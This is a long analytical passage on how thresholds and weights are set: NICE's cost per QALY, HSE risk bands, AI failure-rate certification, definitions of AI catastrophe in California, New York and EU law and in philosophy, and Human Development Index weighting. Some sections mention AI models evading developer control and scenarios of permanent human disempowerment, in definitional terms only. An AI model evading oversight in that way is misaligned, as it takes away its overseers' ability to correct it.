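The government also defends the rise on grounds other than health. It argues that nobody had updated the threshold in over two decades, that companies will have more reason to launch new drugs in Britain, and that the deal protects an industry employing more than 50,000 people. NICE expected the change to add three to five medicines a year. By July, the UK government's *NHS patients get faster access to medicines under new pilots* (2026) reported nine. Some of these may come from appraisals under way when the range changed, so nine in a few months does not show that the forecast was too low. In November, the industry's trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, but it did not have to count the patients who lose out.

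The argument about updating has some force, because a limit fixed in pounds becomes stricter as prices rise. But inflation justifies a higher limit only if the old one was about right, and on Claxton's estimate the NHS was already paying too much. The argument from trade and jobs does not depend on the old limit being right, since a minister can accept that the NHS will lose more health than it gains and still judge that tariff-free exports are worth it. But QALYs do not measure exports, so if trade is the reason for the extra £5,000 per QALY, ministers have given trade a weight by moving the threshold, and the framework does not show what that weight is.

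Edwards objects that the money will come largely from existing care, public health and prevention. The campaigners cite experts who believe that the US deal could cause hundreds of thousands of deaths over ten years. That claim concerns the whole deal, which also commits Britain to raising its spending on innovative medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of national income within a decade, so it does not isolate the effect of an extra £5,000 per QALY.

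### Cliff edges, and bands instead of a line

Wherever a threshold sits, cases just on either side of it get very different treatment. pharmaphorum's *A step forward, but not the finish line* describes many drugs for rare diseases as falling between NICE's standard route, which has an upper limit of £35,000 per QALY, and its ultra-rare route, where the limit can reach £300,000. A drug that costs £90,000 per QALY can pass if NICE admits it to the ultra-rare route, but has little chance if the disease is slightly too common to qualify. The rise in the standard limit narrowed the gap between the top of the standard range and the bottom of the ultra-rare range from £70,000 to £65,000.

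Changing a threshold also means that similar cases can get different decisions before and after the change. NICE normally applies new methods only to appraisals that start after it adopts them. *Rationale for implementation approach* explains that companies with drugs already under review might have delayed their cases to get the higher limit, so NICE applied the new range to ongoing appraisals as well. It did not reopen old refusals. If NICE refused a drug at £32,000 per QALY in February 2026, an identical drug that reached the committee in April could pass, but the first would stay refused unless the company could give a good reason for a new appraisal, such as significant new evidence.

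Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes the change at a threshold less abrupt by using two thresholds. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it suggests that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and that the limit for members of the public should be 1 in 10,000 when others impose the risk on them. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both groups. Between the two thresholds, a firm may run the risk only if it has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable, which means it has to take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

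Suppose a factory can fit a guard to its machines that lowers the yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over ten years, the guard prevents 0.1 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the factory refuse a guard that costs £1 million. Under the HSE's rule, the answer depends on what "grossly" means. The factory can still refuse if a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, but it has to fit the guard if the factor is ten.

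Within the band, a slightly higher risk means a slightly heavier duty, so small errors in measurement matter less than they would near a single line. But the band adds another number to argue about, the factor behind "grossly", and the two lines at its edges still need a defence. The tenfold difference between workers and the public is also a value judgement. One could defend it by pointing out that workers are paid for the risk and can change jobs, but that argument is weaker in a town with one employer.

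NICE's range works a little like the HSE's band, because a committee uses its judgement when a drug falls between the two figures. This makes the outcome less arbitrary for a drug close to the threshold, but harder for outsiders to predict.

### A failure rate for AI systems

No regulator has yet set a comparable threshold for most AI systems. *Bounding the Black Box* describes a procedure that cannot start until a public authority has fixed the tolerated failure rate, δ. The authority also has to list the conditions in which the system must keep working, such as glare or a scratched lens. A tester then feeds the system many slightly altered inputs, measures how often it goes wrong, and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system passes if that bound is no higher than δ. The tester doesn't need to see inside the system, so the method could also work for commercial models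 whose makers keep the details secret.

*Bounding the Black Box* does not let the developer choose the threshold δ, and requires the authority to publish δ and its justification in a public record that affected people can challenge. It compares δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many road deaths society tolerates in exchange for faster travel. Drivers rarely think of speed limits this way, but an authority that published δ would have to acknowledge the trade-off.

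The proposal therefore specifies who should decide more clearly than NICE's rules did for most of NICE's existence, but it doesn't specify how the authority should choose. Its worked example, an automatic emergency brake for cars, takes δ from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. It then divides this allowance between kinds of failure, according to how often a car encounters each condition. Two regulators with the same δ could divide it differently, and one might allow more failures in low sun in return for fewer with a damaged lens.

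### Reasons for putting the line in one place

Some philosophers, known as sufficientarians, hold that justice consists in everyone having enough. They need to say enough of what, and how much is enough. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, find that this literature is "remarkably elusive" about how to identify the threshold. Some writers appeal to an imaginary impartial observer, others offer general criteria for adapting the threshold to a population, and a few suggest a democratic procedure. A regulator would therefore not find a value for δ in this literature.

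Opportunity cost, the value of the alternatives forgone, comes closest to deriving a threshold from facts. If the NHS had a fixed budget and aimed only to produce as many QALYs as possible, it should approve any medicine that costs less per QALY than the care it displaces, and reject the rest. On Claxton's estimate, that would put the threshold at about £12,936 per QALY. NICE can hardly dismiss this reasoning, since under its own methods it considers whether a medicine is a good use of the budget compared with other uses. But the threshold follows only if the aim is to maximise QALYs. Anyone who thinks that severe illness, rarity or a child's age should count for more has a reason to move the threshold, and better data about displaced care would not remove that reason.

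The same ground gives a regulator a reason not to make δ as small as possible. Imagine a braking system that would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause two. If δ were strict enough to keep it off the road for a year, 98 more people would die. This is a strong argument for a looser limit if only the total matters. It is less conclusive for people who think that causing two deaths is worse than failing to prevent two, or who notice that the two might be cyclists who would have survived with the old brakes.

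An authority could ask the public instead. Basili and colleagues prove that certain voting rules can select a threshold without rewarding anyone for lying, if each voter has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it. Simple majority with an odd number of voters is one such rule. Suppose five voters want the NHS to pay at most £13,000, £20,000, £30,000, £35,000 and £50,000 per QALY. A majority prefers £30,000 to any of the others. The voter who wants £50,000 gains nothing by claiming to want £100,000, because £30,000 is still the middle figure.

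This is a fair way to end an argument, but the middle position depends on who votes. The NICE consultation would have given one answer if only organisations had replied and another if only individuals had. No voting rule can correct a further bias. A patient waiting for a new cancer drug knows what a higher threshold would mean for her, but the patient who will lose a physiotherapy appointment because of it does not know that. No charity speaks for people who cannot tell that they belong to this second group. Public support can make a threshold legitimate, but it does not show that the threshold is in the right place. Charlton and colleagues add that a popular value may still be morally indefensible, and that views gathered in society's name may be those of a majority or a special interest.

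Precedent is the easiest ground for regulators to use. An old limit is predictable and consistent with how earlier cases were treated, and people have already lived with its consequences. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours reflects decades of expert deliberation. But a number that makes sense in one field can mean something quite different in another. The aviation limit is a rate per hour, while the proposed test for AI systems measures errors per altered image. A car's camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If each image has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, the car fails about once in 9,000 hours, which is more than 100,000 times as often as aviation allows.

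The borrowed limit may also be impossible to check. *Bounding the Black Box* calculates the number of test images with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. To show a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion images, even if the system never makes a mistake. At a million images a second, the test would take around 73,000 years. A method designed for rare failures could require only about 4.6 billion flawless trials, which is feasible in a simulator but much harder on real roads. Aviation does not face this problem in the same form, because it certifies software largely by tracing how engineers developed it. A regulator who copies aviation's number without that process is setting a new standard and has to justify it separately.

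## What counts as a catastrophe?

The riverside city's limit on the chance of catastrophe applied only to outcomes in the set C, and widening that set was enough to rule out plan A.

Putting an outcome in C is a stronger claim than calling it bad, because no benefit can then justify an option that makes it too likely. The people who write C therefore have to decide which losses to include, such as deaths, destroyed property, lost freedom, and perhaps a lost future. They also have to decide how large the loss must be, whether losses from separate events add up, and whether it matters that the victims can recover. These decisions form part of a theory of value, because they determine which losses a society will not risk for any benefit. Lawmakers and philosophers have made very different choices.

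### More than 50 people, or a billion dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, large developers must publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk" from their most powerful models. A risk counts only if the model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

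- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so 51 of either is enough, but 50 is not. The law never adds casualties and property damage together, so an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold. For the same reason, the figure of about $20 million per person, which comes from dividing the property threshold by the casualty threshold, is not a price.

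The definition changed during the summer of 2025. In the July draft, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the harm had to affect more than 100 people, but it could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, the committee was describing a bill with a threshold of 50. An attack that killed 60 people would have been too small for the July draft but is large enough for the final law. Five linked attacks that killed 40 people each would have met the July threshold, with 200 deaths in total, but would not meet the final law's threshold unless a court treated them as one incident.

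Counting single incidents has practical advantages. Investigators can trace one event to one model more easily than a scattered pattern of harm, and a disaster that strikes all at once can overwhelm hospitals. But 200 deaths over five attacks are as great a loss of life as 200 deaths in one, so a lawmaker who cares mainly about the number of people killed would want the July wording with the September figure.

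The list of conduct changed too. The July draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final law covers a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. If criminals directed a model step by step as it shut down a hospital network and 200 patients died, the July draft would have covered the case, but the final law probably would not.

The amended text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's figures, single-incident condition and list of conduct. An earlier version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to *RTFB the RAISE Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It also states that a fall in share value does not count as damage to property,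 so a cyberattack that destroyed $200 million of equipment and wiped $2 billion off the victim's market value would fall short of the property threshold.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, has nearly the same definition but adds cyber weapons to its list, so it might cover the attack on the hospital network. The agreement among the three texts is weak evidence that 50 is a good figure, because New York and federal lawmakers reused California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* mentions this alignment in its title.

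All three texts also exclude some risks. A developer can ignore the risk from information already available elsewhere in much the same form, and any harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Both exclusions depend on comparing the world with the model to the world without it. Lawful activity of the federal government is also exempt, however many people die. States have constitutional reasons not to regulate the federal government, so California and New York may have included this exemption out of legal caution. The federal bill has the same exemption, even though Congress can regulate federal agencies.

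The federal bill also changes what happens when a risk counts as catastrophic. Independent reviewers would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In the schema's terms, catastrophes would go into the weighted sum, where a large enough benefit can offset them.

Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who must comply. Nobody has a similar duty to review the definition of "catastrophic risk", though legislators can still change it.

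The European Union's AI Act of 2024 instead uses the term "systemic risk", which covers significant harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the harm comes from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation, including manipulation that could undermine democratic processes. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, so a risk can qualify even if nobody would die. The drawback is that somebody still has to decide what "significant" means in each case, and much of that work falls to the developers who sign the code, since they assess their own models and set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

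### Lost potential

Philosophers who study the worst outcomes often consider more than deaths and damage. In 2002 Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that, if it came about, would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Besides extinction, he includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia.

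On these definitions, a disaster that killed half of humanity would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom and Ord would still consider it terrible, but they set existential catastrophes apart because later generations cannot repair them, and because the future could contain far more people than are alive today.

Ord describes humanity's potential as the set of futures still open to us, but he does not settle exactly how to value that set. Suppose there are three possible futures: a modest life on farms, a prosperous industrial world, and the settlement of other stars. One person values them at 10, 50 and 1,000, and another at 10, 50 and 40. Suppose also that humanity's potential is worth as much as the best future available. An event that permanently rules out space settlement then destroys 95% of that potential for the first person and none of it for the second. They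 agree about what happened and which futures remain, but only the first thinks an existential catastrophe has occurred.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make this kind of objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the field's best-known definitions rest on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the views that people should use technology to transcend human limits, that the best world is the one with the most total wellbeing, and that effects on the far future matter most. For example, in a 2013 paper Bostrom counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Humanity would survive but never reach technological maturity, the stage at which it has nearly all feasible control over nature.

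Cremer and Kemp object that few people hold this set of views, and that the researchers who hold it do not represent the people whose future is at stake. They want researchers to separate the study of human extinction from the question of which futures are good, and they want a much wider public to take part in decisions about risk. The choice of definition can affect policy, because someone who counts stagnation as a catastrophe has a reason to press on with a risky technology that someone who counts only extinction may have a reason to stop.

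Defenders of the definition can reply that it doesn't require a detailed picture of the good future. In the same 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that if people are deeply unsure what is valuable, they should preserve their ability to find out. Ord hopes for a "long reflection", in which humanity, once safe from extinction, takes its time deciding what it wants. Almost any ideal of a good life requires somebody to live it, so people with opposed ideals can all want to keep humanity's options open.

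This reply works well for extinction but less well for stagnation. If every country freely voted, again and again, to give up advanced technology until people could no longer reverse the decision, observers could disagree about whether this was a permanent loss of potential or people living as they chose. Appealing to open options can't settle that disagreement, because any lasting choice closes some options and somebody has to say which closures matter. Restricting C to extinction would not make it neutral either, since it would exclude permanent tyranny.

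### Three endpoints

One way to make these ideas more precise is to split existential catastrophe into several outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat it as a family of three endpoints:

- biological extinction, when no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive;
- irreversible collapse, when people may survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation;
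- permanent disempowerment, when people permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, though they may be numerous and well off.

An existential catastrophe, E, occurs if at least one of the three occurs:

$$E = E_{\text{bio}} \cup E_{\text{civ}} \cup E_{\text{agency}}$$

Keeping the endpoints separate prevents an argument for one from being mistaken for an argument for another. For example, evidence that AI could wreck the world economy is not enough to show that it could cause extinction, because people live in scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure.

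A regulator who used E as the set C would need to know how far the endpoints overlap. Suppose a policy carries a 0.4% chance of extinction, a 0.5% chance of collapse and a 0.6% chance of disempowerment. The chance of at least one is 0.6% if the endpoints overlap as much as possible and 1.5% if they never overlap, so the policy could pass or fail a 1% limit on the same three estimates. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint, because that assumes the endpoints are independent. Adding another endpoint to C can never make the constraint looser, so anyone who proposes one is also asking for more caution.

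An analyst has to make further choices before applying each endpoint. For extinction, the analyst has to decide whether descendants who were no longer *Homo sapiens* would carry on humanity's future. Sienicki and Sienicki assume that in the scenarios they examine, the end of the species would also end that future. For collapse, the analyst has to decide which functions matter and how much recovery is enough. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no universal figure for sufficient recovery.

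Disempowerment is the hardest to define. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but they don't calibrate the scale or specify how influence is distributed. If a thousand people used AI to rule everyone else for ever, one analyst could say that humans were still in charge, and another that humanity had lost control of its future. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that calling such a loss existential requires normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

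Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, because a society that has not recovered after 200 years might still recover later. Calling a collapse irreversible is therefore a forecast, and people who share the same values may disagree about it.

### Catastrophe as a distance between two values

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* measures catastrophe on a scale. It considers a designer deciding whether to deploy an AI system, and compares the system's expected performance with two reference values. The baseline value, V<sup>∅</sup>, is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value, V<sup>⊥</sup>, is the value of a course of events unrelated to anything the designer wants. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities out of blocks, this could be a world of randomly placed blocks or one containing only air.

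Performance V is catastrophic to degree η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5 when V is 50 or lower. At that point, the system has undone at least half of what people had built or could expect to build. A robot that knocks over a vase also performs below the baseline, but only slightly.

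The formula measures catastrophe by the designer's preferences, so it produces no result without them. If the designer is a dictator who wants to abolish elections, a system that abolishes them performs better than the baseline. Voters who applied the same formula with their own preferences could reach the opposite conclusion.

The designer also needs a discount factor, γ (gamma), which sets how much each period counts relative to the one before. Suppose a society enjoys a value of 1 every year, loses all of it for 50 years and then recovers completely. With an orthogonal value of 0, the share of the baseline value that it loses is

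$$1-\gamma^{50}$$

This comes to about 92% if γ is 0.95, 39% if γ is 0.99 and 5% if γ is 0.999. With η set at 0.5, the same disaster is catastrophic if γ is 0.95 but not if it is 0.99 or 0.999. Van Dantzig had the same problem with the interest rate in his dike model, and here it affects the definition of catastrophe itself.

The baseline includes progress that people have not yet made. In one worked example, a simple grid in which human activity gradually improves conditions, the baseline value is about 7.8. Today's conditions would contribute 4.1 of this if they lasted for ever, and expected improvements contribute the other 3.7. A system that froze the world as it is would remove those improvements. Because the orthogonal value is zero here, freezing the world is catastrophic to a degree of about 0.47, although nobody would lose anything they already have. This is close to Bostrom's permanent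 stagnation, and Cremer and Kemp could raise the same objection to it.

Even the choice of programming language matters in principle. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* calculates the orthogonal value from the simplest possible pattern of events, the one with the shortest computer program, and which pattern is simplest can depend on the language. The paper argues that all commonly used languages should give similar results and treats the exceptions as pathological. This argument is informal but plausible in Minecraft, where a short program is very unlikely to describe a desirable city. The choice of preferences, discount factor or degree is much more likely to change a verdict.

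The formula scores a system by its expected performance, so a system can pass despite a chance of ruin. Suppose the baseline value is 100, and a system has a 99% chance of producing 110 and a 1% chance of producing 0. Its expected performance is 108.9, so it is not catastrophic to any degree. A regulator who allowed at most a 0.5% chance of ruin would forbid it. The definition therefore cannot specify the set C by itself, because C must contain the individual outcomes that count as catastrophes, before they are averaged with good ones.

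The same researchers, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), used a different lower reference value in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. There, it is what a highly capable agent would achieve for the designer while pursuing a goal unrelated to the designer's own. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which the analyst may place anywhere within a range between the two reference values. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* rejects this kind of lower value because it depends on non-obvious facts about what such an agent would do. The new definition needs fewer facts of this kind, but someone still has to decide how bad performance must be to count as catastrophic, now by choosing the degree η instead of a safety threshold.

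### Three scenarios

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same three scenarios. In the first, an AI system causes five separate incidents in a year, each killing 40 people. In the second, AI helps a small group take lasting control of a country. Nobody dies, but the country's people lose the power to govern themselves. In the third, terrorists use a model to help them build a pathogen that kills half of humanity, and the survivors rebuild over the next two centuries.

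| Definition | Five incidents with 40 deaths each | Lasting loss of self-government, no deaths | Half of humanity dies, then recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and the federal bill | No, unless they count as one incident | No, unless property losses exceed $1 billion | Yes, if the model gave the listed kind of help |
| California's July 2025 draft | Yes, if they form one scheme and involve a listed capability | No, unless losses of money or property exceed $1 billion | Yes, if the model gave the listed kind of help |
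| EU systemic risk | Possibly | Yes, if the effect is significant | Yes |
| Bostrom and Ord | No | Only if it permanently destroys humanity's potential | No |
| Three endpoints | No | Only if humanity as a whole permanently loses its influence | No |
| Catastrophic performance | To a tiny degree, for most designers | Depends on the designer's preferences | Depends on γ and η |

If the loss of self-government spread to the whole world and nobody could ever reverse it, the second and third scenarios would each count as a catastrophe under either California's law or Ord's definition, but not both. This is partly because the two serve different purposes. A legislature needs events that developers can foresee and courts can identify, while Ord wants to know which dangers humanity should prioritise over the coming centuries. But the purpose does not fully determine the definition. California's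 legislators could have written a clause about elections or constitutional government that courts could apply. Because they did not, a developer can publish a complete assessment of catastrophic risk without mentioning the loss of self-government.

The definitions also differ in which disasters they separate. California's groups an incident that kills 51 people with one that kills four billion. Ord's separates a disaster that kills everyone from one that leaves enough survivors to rebuild, but excludes both the incident that kills four billion and the one that kills 51. An official who cared equally about every additional death would find both boundaries strange.

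### Arguing about the word

Two people could agree on every detail of the five incidents and still argue about whether they were a catastrophe. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offers one reason why such arguments last. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, which both describe and evaluate something, so evidence alone does not end disputes about them. The paper applies the idea to intelligence, but "catastrophe" also describes and evaluates.

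In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people in such arguments may be disagreeing about how a word should be used, which they call metalinguistic negotiation. One of their examples is an argument over whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. Both speakers know that he was a horse and how fast he ran, but each uses "athlete" the way they think people should use it. The choice matters because people honour great athletes, so the speakers are also disagreeing about whether to honour a horse.

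In California, the word "catastrophic" determines which dangers a developer has to assess and publish. A legislator who calls five incidents with 40 deaths each a catastrophe may therefore be proposing that developers should have to prepare for them, and a colleague who disagrees may think that duty too heavy. The test from the riverside city, describing the situation without the disputed word, confirms that the dispute is more than verbal. If the legislators replaced "catastrophic risk" with "category one risk" throughout the bill, they would still disagree about what belonged in category one.

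Critics of this account object that people usually take themselves to be arguing about the world. A citizen who calls the end of self-government a catastrophe is thinking about her country, and would be surprised to hear that she was proposing how to use an English word. She also wouldn't be satisfied if everyone adopted her use of the word but did nothing. Plunkett and Sundell can answer that speakers often don't know how their own language works, and that she may be negotiating over a word because of what depends on it. Critics can reply with a simpler explanation, that she and her opponents disagree directly about how bad the outcome is and what to do about it.

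The objection is stronger in the citizen's case than in the legislators', because the legislators are openly deciding how a statute will use a term. On either account, the citizen's dispute with her opponents is practical, so neither a dictionary nor a death toll could settle it.

When people dispute a word because of the duties attached to it, legislators can sometimes meet part of a demand by creating a second term. California's law also defines a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. Developers must report such an incident within 15 days, even if only one person dies. New York generally allows 72 hours. If each of the five incidents came from a loss of control, developers would have to report all of them, although none would count as a catastrophe. The second category, like the first, doesn't cover what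 happened to the citizen who lost her vote.

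## Can weights be set without taking sides?

Losses that fall outside a framework's definition of catastrophe still count in its weighted sum, and the weights determine how much of another benefit makes up for them. A council that would rather not take sides could weight every value equally, ask the public to supply the weights, or rank the values and never trade a higher one for a lower one. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has used equal weights since 1990 in its Human Development Index (HDI), which scores countries on health, education and income.

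### Equal weights in the Human Development Index

The HDI ranks countries and does not choose policies for them. But governments in rich and poor countries follow the rankings closely, as the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) notes in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current formula:

$$\text{HDI} = \left(I_{\text{health}} \times I_{\text{education}} \times I_{\text{income}}\right)^{1/3}$$

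Each I is a number between 0 and 1 that shows where a country falls between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, so Benin, at 60.8 years, scores (60.8 − 20)/65 = 0.628 on health. The income index runs from $100 to $75,000 per person and uses logarithms, so doubling a country's income adds the same amount to its score whether it starts at $1,000 or $10,000. Benin scores 0.396 on education and 0.550 on income, which gives it an HDI of 0.515.

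The three parts had equal weights before 2010 and still do, but that year UNDP changed how it combines them. It replaced the arithmetic mean, which adds the parts and divides by three, with the geometric mean above, which penalises imbalance. Suppose one country scores 0.9 on health, 0.9 on income and 0.3 on education, and another scores 0.65 on all three. The first country scores higher than the second under the old formula (0.70 to 0.65) but lower under the new one (0.62 to 0.65).

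The economist Marc Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, shows that both formulas belong to one family:

$$\text{HDI}_\sigma = \left(\tfrac13 I_{\text{health}}^{\,1-1/\sigma} + \tfrac13 I_{\text{education}}^{\,1-1/\sigma} + \tfrac13 I_{\text{income}}^{\,1-1/\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-1/\sigma}}$$

The number σ (sigma) sets how easily a gain in one part can replace a loss in another. The old index is the limit as σ grows without bound, and the new one is the limit as σ approaches 1. The weights of one third are the same throughout, but the effect of a small gain in any part I is

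$$\tfrac13\left(\frac{\text{HDI}}{I}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

Under the old formula, a small gain in any of the three scores raises the index by one third of that gain. Under the new one, the fraction for Benin is 0.27 for health, 0.43 for education and 0.31 for income. So even with equal weights, the index counts a small gain in Benin's education score about 1.6 times as heavily as the same gain in its health score.

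UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean inside the education index, which combines the schooling adults have had with the schooling children can expect. It reasons that many developing countries have poorly schooled adults but are eager to get every child into school, so progress on one should be able to make up for the other. If UNDP combined the two with a geometric mean as well, Benin's HDI would fall from 0.515 to about 0.495. The choice depends on whether a country should lose points because its older people missed out on school.

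### What the index pays for a year of life

In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) calculated how much extra income would exactly offset the loss of one year of life expectancy in the 2010 index. In Zimbabwe, then the poorest country, it was $0.51 per person per year. A policy there that raised incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened the average life by a year would have improved the country's score. In Qatar the figure was $8,800. The figure for the richest countries was more than 17,000 times Zimbabwe's, although their average income was only 460 times as high.

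Zimbabwe was an extreme case. The next lowest figure was Liberia's, at $5.51, and using it instead reduces the gap to about 1,600 to one. According to a World Bank blog post, Zimbabwe's income happened to be very close to the minimum UNDP had set for the income index. The index is almost zero near that minimum, so a tiny rise in income has a huge effect under a geometric mean.

The minimum is now $100, and the price of a year of life under today's rules is easy to work out. For a country with income Y and life expectancy L, the yearly income that offsets a year of life is roughly

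$$\frac{Y \ln(Y/100)}{L-20}$$

The next table compares this price with the price under an arithmetic mean that uses the same minimums and maximums. The first and last countries are imaginary.

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $500 | 55 | $51 | $23 |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $388 | $339 |
| Rich | $50,000 | 83 | $5,090 | $4,930 |

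Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth about 10% of income in every country, so its value in the rich country is 100 times its value in the poor one. This gap comes from the logarithm, which both versions use. The geometric mean lowers the value in all three countries, but lowers it proportionally most in the poor country, so the ratio rises to more than 200 to one.

The minimum income matters a great deal for the poorest countries. In a hypothetical country with an income of $180 and a life expectancy of 47, the geometric mean values a year of life at 38 cents if the minimum is $170, and at $3.92 if it is $100. UNDP chose $100 because official statistics miss much of what very poor people grow or make for themselves. That is a sensible response to incomplete statistics, but the choice also changes the value placed on a year of life tenfold.

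Income above the maximum of $75,000 adds nothing to a country's score, and nine countries, including Qatar, were over that limit in 2023. If life expectancy in one of these countries is below its own maximum of 85, no amount of extra income can make up for a fall in it. The index therefore gives life expectancy absolute priority over extra income in Qatar, while in Benin extra income can still make up for a loss of life expectancy.

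### The defence of the index

Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at the UNDP office that produces the HDI, defended the 2010 formula in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that critics were wrong to read the index's trade-offs as prices, because it measures capabilities, meaning people's real opportunities to lead lives they value. In his view, income expands these opportunities a great deal when it buys food and shelter, but very little once people have such things. The trade-offs differ hugely between rich and poor countries because extra income does almost nothing for capabilities in rich ones. He added that societies may also value things other than capabilities, so the index does not show what a year of life is worth.

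This explains why the price of a year of life should rise with income, but it doesn't justify the figure for Zimbabwe. If the index measures capabilities, a price of $0.51 means that an extra 52 cents a year does more for a Zimbabwean's opportunities than another year of life, even though people must be alive to have any opportunities. Rodríguez has a better argument for the geometric mean itself. He points out that a country should care more about improving health after an HIV epidemic than it did before, but under the old formula the importance of a gain in health never changed.

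Ravallion found the defence inconsistent because, if trade-offs do not matter, UNDP had no reason to object to how freely the old formula let one part replace another. He proposed using the Chakravarty index instead, which also gives more importance to whatever a country lacks. Rodríguez replied that Ravallion had offered no normative reason for dropping the special treatment of income. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* later found that Chakravarty's formulas produce more sensible trade-offs, while the HDI produces more sensible rankings, so choosing between them requires deciding which of these matters more.

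The economist Sudhir Anand made a more basic objection in *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018). As Fleurbaey reports it, Anand held that a year of life should count the same for rich and poor, whereas the new index adds less for an extra year in a country with low income and little schooling. Fleurbaey answers that anyone would rather have an additional year in comfort than in poverty, so the comfortable year adds more to a life. The worse-off can still have a stronger claim to help, so it doesn't follow that saving lives in Italy matters more than saving them in Zimbabwe. But expressing that claim requires a separate formula that combines the countries' scores into a judgement about the world, and UNDP has never published one. Readers who use the country scores to judge where help should go are therefore supplying that formula themselves, perhaps without noticing.

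Others disliked the new formula because of its results. Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi complained that it made Africa look worse. Rodríguez calculated that the average for sub-Saharan Africa was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. He said people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. That is fair if the principles have independent support. But a result like the one for Zimbabwe can also be evidence against a principle, just as a moral theory loses credibility if it recommends something monstrous.

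All the parties to this dispute could accept weights of one third. They disagreed about the mean, the logarithm and the minimums, which also weigh one value against another. Most people have no view about geometric means, so Ravallion's calculation made the disagreement easier to see by expressing it as a trade that many do have a view about, a year of life for 52 cents.

### Asking people for the weights

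UNDP never asked Zimbabweans what a year of life was worth to them, but a framework could take its weights from the people its decisions affect. In allocating donated livers, for example, they would have to decide how much distance should count against medical urgency. One rule ranks every patient in the country by urgency minus a fixed penalty for each 100 kilometres from the donor hospital. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 34 and is 600 kilometres away, and another has an urgency of 30 and is 100 kilometres away. The sicker patient gets the liver, by 31 to 29.5, if the penalty is 0.5 points, but the nearer patient gets it, by 29 to 28, if the penalty is 1 point.

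The penalty is a weight whose consequences researchers can estimate. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible liver allocation policies using American patient records. For each policy they recorded deaths, differences in access between regions, how far livers travelled and how sick the recipients were. They identified the policies in the Pareto set and left the choice among them to policymakers. A sicker patient in a remote region has a better chance of getting a liver if distance counts for little, but longer journeys cost more and can damage the liver.

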